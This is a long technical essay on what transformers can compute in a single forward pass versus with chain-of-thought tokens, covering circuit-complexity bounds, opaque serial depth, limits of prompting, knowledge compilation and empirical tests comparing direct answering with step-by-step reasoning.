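Li and colleagues showed that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, using about one token per gate. The circuit's depth no longer matters, because each gate's value is available as input when the model computes the next gate.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The text doesn't include the tape, so the model has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up all the earlier moves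 to find the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. Attention can do each of these operations in a few layers.

A transformer with polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P. It can't solve problems outside P, because polynomially many forward passes, each taking polynomial time, take polynomial time in total. But if the number of tokens grows only in proportion to log n, the model stays within TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their survey.

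These results also depend on idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses simplified attention, which averages only the highest-scoring positions, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the computation. Brösamle and Eckstein get the same simulation with ordinary attention and rounded numbers, as long as depth and width grow logarithmically. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so the general conclusion doesn't seem to depend on unrealistic precision. But the theorems only establish that each problem has some transformer that solves it, and different problems may need different weights.

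### A bound that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that holds even if TC0 = P. The task is to follow a chain of lookups through tables in the prompt. In a simplified version, one table lists each employee's manager, another each manager's office, and another each office's alarm code, and the question is which code belongs to Ana's manager's office. (In the full version, the question also supplies an extra value for most of the lookups.) The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, with the alarm codes first. A transformer processes each position using only that position and earlier ones, so it cannot tell which office will matter while it processes the codes. The paper proves that a transformer with L layers can compose L functions in this way only if its width, precision or number of heads grows as a power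 of the prompt length.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed earlier that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters.

The obvious objection is that the multi-layer bound takes effect only at absurd prompt lengths. The proof defines

K = (HdpL)⁸ · 8^(2L²),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the width and p the number of bits of precision. Even the smallest table has K raised to the power (1 + 8 + … + 8^(L−1)) + 1 entries, at one token per entry. Take a model with two layers and set H, d and p all to 1, which is smaller than any real transformer. Then K = 2⁸ × 8⁸ = 2³², and the table has K¹⁰ = 2³²⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶ tokens. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

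I take the objection to be correct.

The theorem rules nothing out at the lengths of real prompts. Real models may still be unable to compose functions reliably, since the huge numbers come from the method of proof and the true threshold may be far lower. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* includes anecdotal examples of language models of the time failing at small compositions, in prompts much too short for these bounds to apply.

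### What a model could compute and what it learns

All these results concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and training may not produce those weights. Addition is in AC0, yet Nye and colleagues' largest model failed to learn to add two eight-digit numbers without a scratchpad.

He and colleagues found the same gap in a controlled setting. One of their tasks has a known TC0 circuit, even though the order of the moves matters to some extent. Small transformers trained to answer it directly got only a quarter of the cases right on lists of 128 moves. A model would get this score by working out the part of the answer that depends only on counting and guessing the rest. On the cup task, models with two, four and eight layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 moves before going wrong. The number of moves grew faster than the number of layers, so the models were probably combining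 some moves in parallel, as a circuit would.

Much larger models can do worse. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 orientations. The prompt stated the result of every rotation from every orientation. With only four rotations and no chain of thought, none of the models got more than 3% right, while Qwen3-32B got 62% right with its full chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did just as badly on an easier version that amounts to adding four numbers modulo 60. Circuit classes don't explain failures on such short inputs.

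In experiments by Feng and colleagues, transformers with three layers learned to write out nearly perfect solutions, while models with up to five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. But the arithmetic expressions had only four to six operators, and the theorem doesn't predict failure at that size. The low scores probably have more to do with the small number of layers and the difficulty of learning the task from answers alone.

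There is less theory about what transformers can learn than about what they can express. Huang and colleagues gave the first proof that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a transformer an NC1-complete task with a chain of thought. Their model has a single layer, and the task is an artificial one similar to the cups. For some versions of the task, a model trained on short lists can handle much longer ones. For others, it can only handle lists a constant factor longer, but it can then train on its own written solutions, doubling the length with each round.

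If a task needs more and more rounds as the cases grow, a developer has good reason to expect direct answering to fail on large ones. For a task in TC0, direct answering may or may not work, and the developer can only find out by testing the actual model.

### Opaque serial depth

Circuit classes say nothing about how deep one particular model is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore proposed a number for individual models. They define the depth of a neural network as

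Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C),

where C ranges over all circuits of polynomial size that compute the same function f as the network. The wires carry ordinary numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers or take the larger of them, or it can apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between two points at which a person could read the intermediate result. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so it is the depth of one forward pass.

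Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so a unit needs one multiplication and one check for a negative value. The depth is 2.
- In the second, the multiplications happen in parallel and count as 1. Adding four numbers in pairs takes 2 more, and the check takes 1. The depth is 4.
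- The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition. The depth is 3.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths and got 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

These figures are upper bounds, because any circuit that computes the same function provides one, and finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. An automatic calculator gives 5,728 for the smallest Gemma model instead of 4,490, only because it misses some simplifications found by hand. A deep forward pass doesn't mean that the model can carry out thousands of steps of a task, because training determines how it uses the depth. The Qwen3 models that failed at four rotations are also thousands of operations deep. A single pass can't do a task that requires more sequential operations than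 the bound allows, but for most tasks nobody can prove how many are required.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition more specific, mainly by setting out which intermediate results count as readable. The model must have learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, every possible output must have kept a meaning from that training, and developers must not have retrained the model to treat them as a different kind of data. Ordinary written reasoning meets these conditions, even if later training has made it hard to follow. Internal states that are fed back into the model without becoming text do not, so a model that takes 1,000 such steps is 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

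They also allow any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The gates are more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

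Among open-source models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. One exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high figure comes from long sequences of operations that compute very little. They attribute this to a flaw in their definition of depth. For OpenAI's Astra, they have only Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4. They note that the models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

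The formula doesn't include the prompt's content, and it includes the prompt's length only inside a logarithm. Doubling the input of the 60-layer model to 262,144 tokens adds one operation per layer and raises the depth from 4,920 to 4,980.

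## Why a longer prompt does not supply the missing steps

Doubling the prompt of the 60-layer model added 60 operations of depth. Writing a single intermediate token gives the model another forward pass, and so up to 4,920 more operations in sequence. To gain as much depth from the prompt alone, a developer would have to double it 82 times, to about 6 × 10²⁹ tokens. A longer prompt can supply information, and for some tasks the right information makes the missing steps unnecessary. For other tasks, there is a fairly simple argument that no prompt of reasonable length can do this.

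### Building the prompt into the circuit

The argument starts from the circuit for a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, convert a transformer with d layers into a circuit of threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) some number of their inputs are 1 and are about as powerful as majority gates. The depth of the circuit is

3 + (9 + 2a)d,

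where a is the depth needed to add up a list of rounded numbers. Neither a nor d depends on the length of the input.

Suppose the first m tokens of the input are always the same prompt and only the last n tokens change. The wires that carry the prompt have fixed values, so we can remove them. An AND gate can ignore a wire that is always 1, and its output is always 0 if one of its wires is always 0. A threshold gate that needs five ones and has two wires fixed at 1 becomes a gate that needs three ones from the remaining wires. This leaves a circuit that takes only the last n tokens as input and is no deeper than the original. Its size is polynomial in m + n, and therefore in n if m is polynomial in n.

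This argument holds however clever the prompt is and however long it took to write, even if each length of case gets a different prompt. Theorists call such a prompt advice, meaning extra input that may depend on the length of the case but not on its content. The circuits for different lengths can then be unrelated, and the problems they can solve make up non-uniform TC0. If a problem lies outside this class, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer it directly at every length, even with the best prompt of polynomial length for each.

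Merrill and Sabharwal prove the converse, that advice is enough for everything inside the class. They construct a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d described in its prompt. For each level of the circuit, one layer looks up the values of the earlier gates that each gate refers to, and the next counts the ones among those values and compares the count with the gate's threshold. A longer prompt could describe a deeper circuit, but the model would need more layers to evaluate it in this way, such as 200 layers for a circuit with 100 levels.

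A prompt can supply a result that is arbitrarily hard to obtain, provided the result is the same for every input of a given length. Suppose we number all computer programs and ask, for an input of n tokens, whether program n ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for every n, but for any particular n the answer is a single word, which the prompt could contain. If the result varies between inputs of the same length, the prompt can't supply it without listing the results for all of them.

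This limit, like those on a single pass without a prompt, depends on an unproved conjecture for problems such as deriving facts from if-then rules, and it concerns inputs that grow without bound. An experiment on short inputs is consistent with it. In the rotation task of He and colleagues, the Qwen3 models almost always failed without a chain of thought, even though the prompt contained every fact they needed.

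### The lookup table

A prompt that listed every case with its answer would remove the steps from any task with a limited number of cases. But there are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so a list for multiplying two of them would need 8.1 billion products. Even if each product took only one token, a prompt of a million tokens would hold one product in 8,100. Leaving out pairs that differ only in their order would only halve the list. Moving to six-digit numbers would make the list a hundred times longer, while long multiplication would go from 25 single-digit multiplications to 36.

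The one-sentence rule for long multiplication determines every entry in this table, but it can only replace the table if someone carries it out.

A prompt can also contain something between the rule and the full table. If we split the numbers into two-digit blocks, a table of 10,000 products is enough, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes nine lookups instead of 25 single-digit multiplications. Three-digit blocks reduce this to four lookups but require a table of a million products. Each digit added to the blocks makes the table a hundred times larger, and the model still has to add up the results.

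Multiplication is in TC0, so a model may still be able to do it directly, without a table. The count only shows that if a particular model can't, listing the answers in the prompt is not a realistic way to fix that.

### The program in the prompt and its execution in the tokens

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, which makes prompting "Turing-complete" in the paper's terms. This does not contradict the points above, because the prompt contains only the program, and the transformer still writes as many intermediate tokens as the computation needs.

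The program is for an imaginary machine with two tapes, A and B. Each tape is an endless row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the machine reads one cell of each tape at a time. An instruction can move one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell has a certain value, or stop. The prompt writes the distance of a jump as a row of plus or minus signs, so 23 different tokens are enough for programs of any length.

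For example, this program adds a 1 to the end of a row of ones on tape A, starting from the leftmost:

1. Move right.
2. If the cell contains 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write 1.
4. Stop.

The machine takes eight steps with three ones on the tape and 2,002 steps with a thousand, although the program has four instructions in both cases. The transformer records each step in tokens. If we ignore the way Qiu and colleagues encode the input, the record is 12 tokens long for three ones and 4,000 for a thousand. The transformer reconstructs the contents of the tapes from this record, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines.

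Simulating t steps of a two-tape Turing machine takes a number of tokens proportional to t. If the machine has more tapes, their contents have to be stored on two, which adds a factor of log t and brings the total to O(t log t) tokens. For a million steps, the logarithm is about 20. The length of the prompt depends only on the program. A two-tape Turing machine with K states, not counting the halting state, becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions.

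Qiu and colleagues point out that the prompt can't contain every answer, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. They also argue that the written steps are necessary, because transformers without them can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. This second argument is weak, because the proof they rely on covers only a restricted form of attention, and counting is possible in TC0.

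Running time is a better reason why a longer prompt can't supply the missing steps. One forward pass over n tokens takes roughly n² operations, because each position attends to all earlier ones. The time hierarchy theorem, from 1965, shows that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². If the prompt is the same for all inputs, a transformer can't solve these problems at every input length without intermediate reasoning steps. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

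The theorem is about a transformer with weights set by hand and exact arithmetic. It doesn't prove that a trained model can follow every program in its prompt without mistakes.

### Computational irreducibility

Some programs have shortcuts, and a model that knows the shortcut needs fewer tokens. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many simple processes have no shortcut, so the only way to get the result is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. A well-known example is Rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, yet the pattern looks random. Wolfram conjectures that nobody can predict the pattern much faster than by running the rule.

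Rule 90 produces a similarly intricate pattern. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. A single comparison replaces all 1,024 steps, and the same shortcut works for any number of steps that is a power of two. So it is risky to infer that a process has no shortcut just because nobody has noticed one.

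Irreducibility is related to the argument about circuits but is much less precise, because it is not always clear what counts as a shortcut. For example, following the five cups seems to require one step per move, but neighbouring moves can be combined. Complexity theory offers a more exact version of the claim for some systems. Predicting Rule 110, another of these patterns, is P-complete, so if TC0 ≠ P, no fixed number of layers is enough at every length. Most processes that people call irreducible have no such proof. The idea is mainly useful as a reminder that knowing the rule of a process completely may not help much in predicting its outcome.

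### What a prompt can change in a trained model

So far, we have assumed that the model has the best possible weights. In practice, the prompt's author has to work with the weights that training produced, which further restricts what a prompt can do.

We can see part of it in a single attention step, which takes a weighted average of what it reads. With a prompt in front of the case, the average becomes

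w × (average over the prompt) + (1 − w) × (average over the case).

In the first layer, the prompt shrinks all the attention weights on the case by the same factor, so the weighted average over the words of the case is the same as it would be without the prompt. The prompt can add information and reduce the influence of the case, but it can't make the model pay more attention to one word of the case relative to another. It can do this in later layers, but only through the information it has added, which has already changed the first layer's results.

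To get around the limits of text, researchers have tried soft prompts, which are trained lists of numbers instead of words. In one version, prefix-tuning, the developer trains these numbers for every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that longer prefixes improved results up to a length of 200 for summarization and 10 for describing tables in words, after which performance dropped slightly. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no tuned prompt can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights memorize certain small datasets. In the paper's example, two inputs share a token for which the model has to produce different outputs.

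*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Soft prompts improved its predictions for a mixture of just two coins, but couldn't make them optimal.

Suppose we pick one of two coins at random and flip it repeatedly. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The best prediction for the next flip is a 68% chance of heads after one head and 80% after ten heads in a row. The original network would predict 67% and 92%. If we put two heads and two tails in the prompt, it predicts 81% after ten heads, which is about right, but only 57% after one. An ordinary prompt acts like additional flips, and no number of additional flips can make the network predict as if there were only two kinds of coin. Changing the weights can, because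 it changes how the network updates its predictions.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. If the prompt is much shorter than the output, its average effect on each output token becomes negligible. (The transformer of Qiu and colleagues avoids this because its idealized attention can pick out one token from a text of any length.) If the prompt is much too long, any given answer becomes almost equally likely for any two questions that have the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts" and recommend keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's.

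This advice seems to go well beyond the theorems. The length at which a prompt becomes too long depends on the model and could be enormous. If one token's attention score is 20 points higher than the others', it gets as much weight as 485 million of them combined. The theorem about long prompts also assumes that the answer is longer than the question, whereas in a classification task the answer is usually a single label. In Prompt-Level Distillation, 4,630 tokens of rules preceded each agreement, and the student models could still tell the agreements apart.

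Yu and colleagues also ask when a prompt that works on N examples will work on new ones. They find that N generally has to be larger than the length of the prompt, since a longer prompt could in effect store the examples. Their guarantee is very weak for realistic numbers. With 4,630 tokens of rules, 7,191 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows the success rates on the original and new examples to differ by up to 7.7, although they can never differ by more than 1. Lowering this limit to 0.1 would take about 43 million examples. The guarantee has to cover every possible string of tokens, including gibberish that happens to trigger the right answers. Readable rules are probably much less likely to fit the examples by accident.

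A good prompt may also exist without anyone finding it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Failing to find such a prompt therefore does not prove that none exists, though the search may be much easier in practice than in the worst case.

### Which part of the problem is known in advance

Logicians were studying a similar problem in the 1990s under the name "knowledge compilation". A knowledge base is a set of logical statements that stays the same while people keep asking new questions about it. Spending a long time rewriting the knowledge base can be worthwhile if it makes every later question quick to answer.

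Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, describe such a problem as a pair (x, y), where x is the fixed part and y is the varying part. The problem is compilable to a class C, such as P, if there is a function f whose output has polynomial size and a problem S′ in C such that

(x, y) has the answer yes exactly when (f(x, |y|), y) is a yes-case of S′.

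Here |y| is the length of y. If y is the new case, f(x, |y|) corresponds to the system prompt. The definition allows unlimited time to compute f, but the result cannot be a giant lookup table. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) explains that limiting this computation to polynomial time would remove the theoretical benefit of preprocessing, while an exponentially large result would be useless in practice.

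Cadoli and colleagues give the example of a lunch with either a sandwich or a salad, and either water or coke. Checking whether a given lunch is allowed is easy. Checking whether a statement follows from the rules means making sure it is true of every allowed lunch. There are only four here, but with 30 such choices there would be more than a billion. The choices in this example are independent, so there is an obvious shortcut, but in general they can restrict each other in complicated ways.

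Almost certainly, no method can compile every knowledge base of this kind into a compact form that answers such questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) credits this classical result to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. The main step of the proof is to find one knowledge base that contains the material for every puzzle of a given size.

Ten yes-or-no variables give 960 conditions of the form "at least one of these three is true", where any of the three may be negated. Each condition gets a switch, and the knowledge base consists of the 960 statements "if this switch is on, its condition holds". A puzzle is a selection of these conditions, and it has no solution exactly when the knowledge base implies that the selected switches can't all be on. Anyone who compiled this one knowledge base could quickly solve every puzzle with ten variables. The same construction works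 for any number of variables, and the number of conditions grows only as the cube of that number.

Such puzzles are NP-complete. If all these knowledge bases were compilable, polynomial-time programs with advice of polynomial length could solve every problem in NP. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The first level of this hierarchy includes questions such as whether a puzzle has a solution, the second includes questions such as whether some move works against every possible reply, and each further level adds another move or reply. After a collapse, questions at the hundredth level would be no harder than questions at the second. Most researchers consider this very unlikely.

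In this construction, the knowledge base is completely known in advance, and all the difficulty comes from which switches are on. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) states the general principle that if only one part of a problem makes it hard, preprocessing the other part doesn't help. Long multiplication is hard because of the numbers, which vary, whereas the confidentiality agreements were hard mostly because of the meaning of the 17 claims, which was fixed.

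The result on knowledge bases applies to more than direct answering, because it holds even with polynomial time after the question arrives. A model that writes polynomially many intermediate tokens has at most polynomial time, so even a perfect prompt and a long chain of thought would not be enough for every case. To allow direct answers, preprocessing would have to reduce the problem to TC0, not just to polynomial time.

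These are worst-case results. *Compilability of Abduction* proves that preprocessing doesn't simplify abduction, the search for hypotheses that explain an observation, but notes that this only means some hard cases remain. Preprocessing may still help with many of the others, or allow a good approximation. Cadoli and colleagues report that some problems about revising beliefs given new information become solvable in polynomial time after preprocessing.

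### Reasoning before the question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested precomputation on language models. They split mathematical problems into a context and a question. The model first saw only the context and wrote down inferences and calculations that might be useful later. It then received the question with these notes in place of the original context. Unlike a general system prompt, the notes are specific to one context, but they can be reused for several questions about it.

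In one of the problems, from a mathematics competition, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is for how many values of n up to 2,024 Bob can force a win. Nearly all the reasoning is about the game, whose rules are in the context. Working up from small stacks shows that Bob wins when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. With this rule in the notes, the model only has to count the 404 values with remainder 0 and the 405 with remainder 2, for a total of 809. The notes would not help if the question changed the moves to 1 or 3 tokens, because Bob would then win whenever n is even.

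Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on school-level problems, and four reasoning models on 60 competition problems. With the notes, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy, although one of the reasoning models, o1, gained little. Using more computation to produce the notes improved accuracy by up to another 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. However, five sets of notes for the same context generally worked better than ten.

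The advantage disappeared on the school problems when the models could write at length after the question. They then did slightly better without the notes, perhaps, as Lin and colleagues suggest, because the notes contained distracting material. The pattern was similar when an agent had to add features to software. The notes saved up to a third of the tokens at low budgets, but at high budgets the agent did better without them. (This test only measured whether the agent edited the right files.)

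Writing the notes also uses tokens. With ten questions per context, the notes reduced the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that tokens cost ten times as much when a user is waiting for them. With few questions per context, the notes could raise the total cost.

To find out when notes help most, Lin and colleagues had another language model estimate how predictable each question was from its context, and divided the school problems into five groups by predictability. Notes helped most with the most predictable questions. This could be because a model can only prepare an answer to a question it anticipates, but the predictable questions were also much simpler, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of predictability and simplicity. The notes may already contain the answer to a simple question, or a number one step away from it, while a complicated question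 may require a chain of new calculations even if the model anticipated it.

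## Testing whether a task needs intermediate tokens

Suppose a new set of rules raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The rules may have replaced reasoning that the model would otherwise have had to write out, or they may have supplied information it couldn't have worked out by reasoning, such as which label the annotators prefer in doubtful cases. To tell which happened, a developer has to test both the old and new prompts, with and without written reasoning.

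### Four conditions on the same cases

The test uses a plain prompt, which contains only the task and the answer format, and a rule prompt, which adds the rules. The developer runs each prompt both with direct answering and with step-by-step reasoning, on the same cases each time. None of these cases were used to write the rules. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Rules replace the steps | Rules and steps fix different errors |
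|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, direct | 70% | 70% |
| Plain prompt, with steps | 80% | 80% |
| Rule prompt, direct | 80% | 80% |
| Rule prompt, with steps | 80% | 90% |

Under the plain prompt, steps are worth 10 points. If they were worth nothing, the model would not need intermediate tokens for these cases and the developer could stop there. Otherwise, the share of the benefit that the rules recover without steps is

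share recovered = (rules direct − plain direct) ÷ (plain with steps − plain direct).

This is 100% in both columns, although the rules replaced the steps in only one. In the other, the rules might correct the format of ten answers in a hundred while the steps solve ten hard cases, so the gains add up when the model has both. The developer should therefore also run the rule prompt with steps, and check whether the rules and the steps fixed the same cases.

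Faisal and colleagues ran all four conditions with their short pieces of advice. They did not calculate the share recovered, but their averages are enough to work it out. With thinking off, the advice raised the accuracy of the Qwen students by 4.46 points, which left them 16.8 points short of thinking mode with the original prompt. Thinking therefore raised their accuracy by 21.26 points with the original prompt, and the advice recovered 4.46 ÷ 21.26, or about 21%, of that gain. The Gemma students gained 2.56 points from the advice and remained 1.3 points short, so the advice recovered 2.56 ÷ 3.86, or about 66%. These students often wrote out some working with thinking off, so the figures are at best upper limits on what the advice alone replaced.

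Gemma's figure is also fragile because thinking helped it so little. If the advice had gained one point less, Gemma's share would be 40% instead of 66%, while Qwen's would only drop from 21% to 16%. With thinking on, the advice still added an average of 1.6 points across both families, compared with 3.5 points with thinking off, so some of the advice apparently corrected errors that thinking leaves in place.

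The share also depends on how long the model may think. In an experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Suppose direct answers were right 75% of the time and rules raised this to 80%. The rules would recover 69% of the gain from the 385-token traces but only 41% of the gain from the 1,100-token traces. The longest traces would be less accurate than direct answers, which would make steps look harmful. The best thinking budget to use is the one that gives the highest accuracy on separate validation cases.

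Getting a model to answer directly takes some care. Researchers at the Wharton business school used the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Models sometimes reason despite such instructions, as in studies cited by the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Turning off thinking mode is more reliable, though the response may still contain steps. For Qwen3, the software then puts an empty reasoning block before the response, and the developers trained the model to respond right after it, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. If the provider allows it, the tester can also start the response with "Answer:", which makes the model very likely to give the answer next.

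### Sorting the cases by dependent steps

An average over all cases can hide the point where the model starts to fail, since it may answer the short cases directly and fail on the long ones. The developer therefore next estimates the serial depth of each case by counting the steps in its longest dependent chain. Calculating the total for 12 items at 5 euros, less a 10% discount, plus 6 euros for shipping, takes three dependent steps (60, 54, 60). Converting thirty prices from one currency to another takes more work, but its longest chain is a single step.

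*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answering with a chain of thought on Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which has a separate thinking mode. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), the chain of thought raised every model's score by 54 to 68 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points for the smaller Qwen model to a gain of 23.2 for the larger one. HumanEval hardly tests direct answering, however, because a program is itself a long string of tokens.

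The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B on the two mathematics benchmarks by number of steps.

| Benchmark and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, with steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| MATH, direct | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, with steps | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

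Problems with more steps also tend to be harder in other ways, such as being longer and easier to misread. If this were the main reason direct answering gets worse, accuracy should also fall when the model writes out its steps, but it falls only slightly. This is good evidence that the length of the chain matters. The step counts are rough, though, because Kurtulush counted calculator steps in the reference solution for GSM8K and equations for MATH, which treats two independent subtotals as two steps. Only 14 of the GSM8K problems had seven or more steps.

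It is unclear from the table why writing out steps adds more than 40 points on problems that need only one step. A model should easily be able to do a single multiplication in one forward pass. Choosing the right operation from the text may be part of the difficulty, or models that learned to write out solutions may do badly when they can't. Either way, the decline from left to right is better evidence about serial depth than the size of the gap. Kurtulush also acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of written intermediate results from that of the extra computation that comes with writing them.

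Before collecting most of the data, Kurtulush had assigned each benchmark to a complexity class and to a typical operation, such as following a chain of references. As a check, another model, Gemma-2-27B, labelled the operations in 964 individual questions. The two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.293, where 0 is the agreement one would expect by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The target had been 0.7. Agreement was 96% on GSM8K but only 1.5% on ARC. Kurtulush argues that the depth classes survive this, because the disputed operations mostly belong to the same class. But "P-complete" is an odd description of GSM8K, whose problems have between two and eight steps. Counting the steps in each case seems more useful than giving a whole benchmark a label. (Kurtulush took the idea of a depth limit from the bound on composing functions by Chen, Peng and Wu, and agrees that it says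 nothing about prompts of realistic length.)

Two conditions can have the same total score but differ on individual cases, so the cases are worth comparing too. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.5% on ARC both with and without steps, but it got 39 questions right only with steps and another 39 only without them. On MMLU, the counts were 80 and 44, out of 800 questions. McNemar's test, which Kurtulush used, is based only on these disagreements and measures whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. For a quick estimate, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of cases. For MMLU, that is √124 ÷ 800, or 1.4 percentage points, compared with a difference of 4.5 points.

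### A plan is not enough

Sprague, Yin and colleagues had already found much the same division between tasks, on a larger scale, in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). They collected 1,218 comparisons of direct answering and chain of thought from 110 conference papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets gave similar results.

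On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The equals sign is of limited use for predicting the gain, because it may appear only after the model has written out its steps. But a developer can run a few hundred cases with steps and search the responses for equations, which is cheap. Among the remaining questions, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when steps would help. Even the need to chain several facts together was apparently not a reliable sign, since MuSiQue, which requires this, showed no overall gain, while StrategyQA, which also requires several steps, showed a gain for 10 of the 14 models.

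The paper's most relevant experiment for prompt writers separates planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The model first writes a plan as a short program, which has to divide 48 by 1.2. The result is then obtained in one of three ways: the model gives it at once, the model works through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter runs the program. For logic puzzles, the plan is a set of formal statements, and an automated theorem prover replaces the interpreter.

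For many models and datasets, the plan alone accounted for only a minor part of the gain from a chain of thought. Most of the gain came from working through the plan step by step, and having an external tool execute it usually did better still. A plan written for one question is more specific than anything a system prompt could contain, so if it recovers little of the benefit, general instructions about method are unlikely to recover more on tasks of this kind. The models date from 2024 and wrote the plans themselves, so some plans were probably wrong, but the tools' better results show that many were good enough to run.

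### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Kurtulush predicted that steps would lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC by adding noise, but the results did not support this. Steps do lower accuracy on some other tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse when they think aloud. In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow an artificial grammar and has to decide whether a new string follows it too. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with steps. Six of seven other models also did worse with steps, by about 2 to 9 percentage points.

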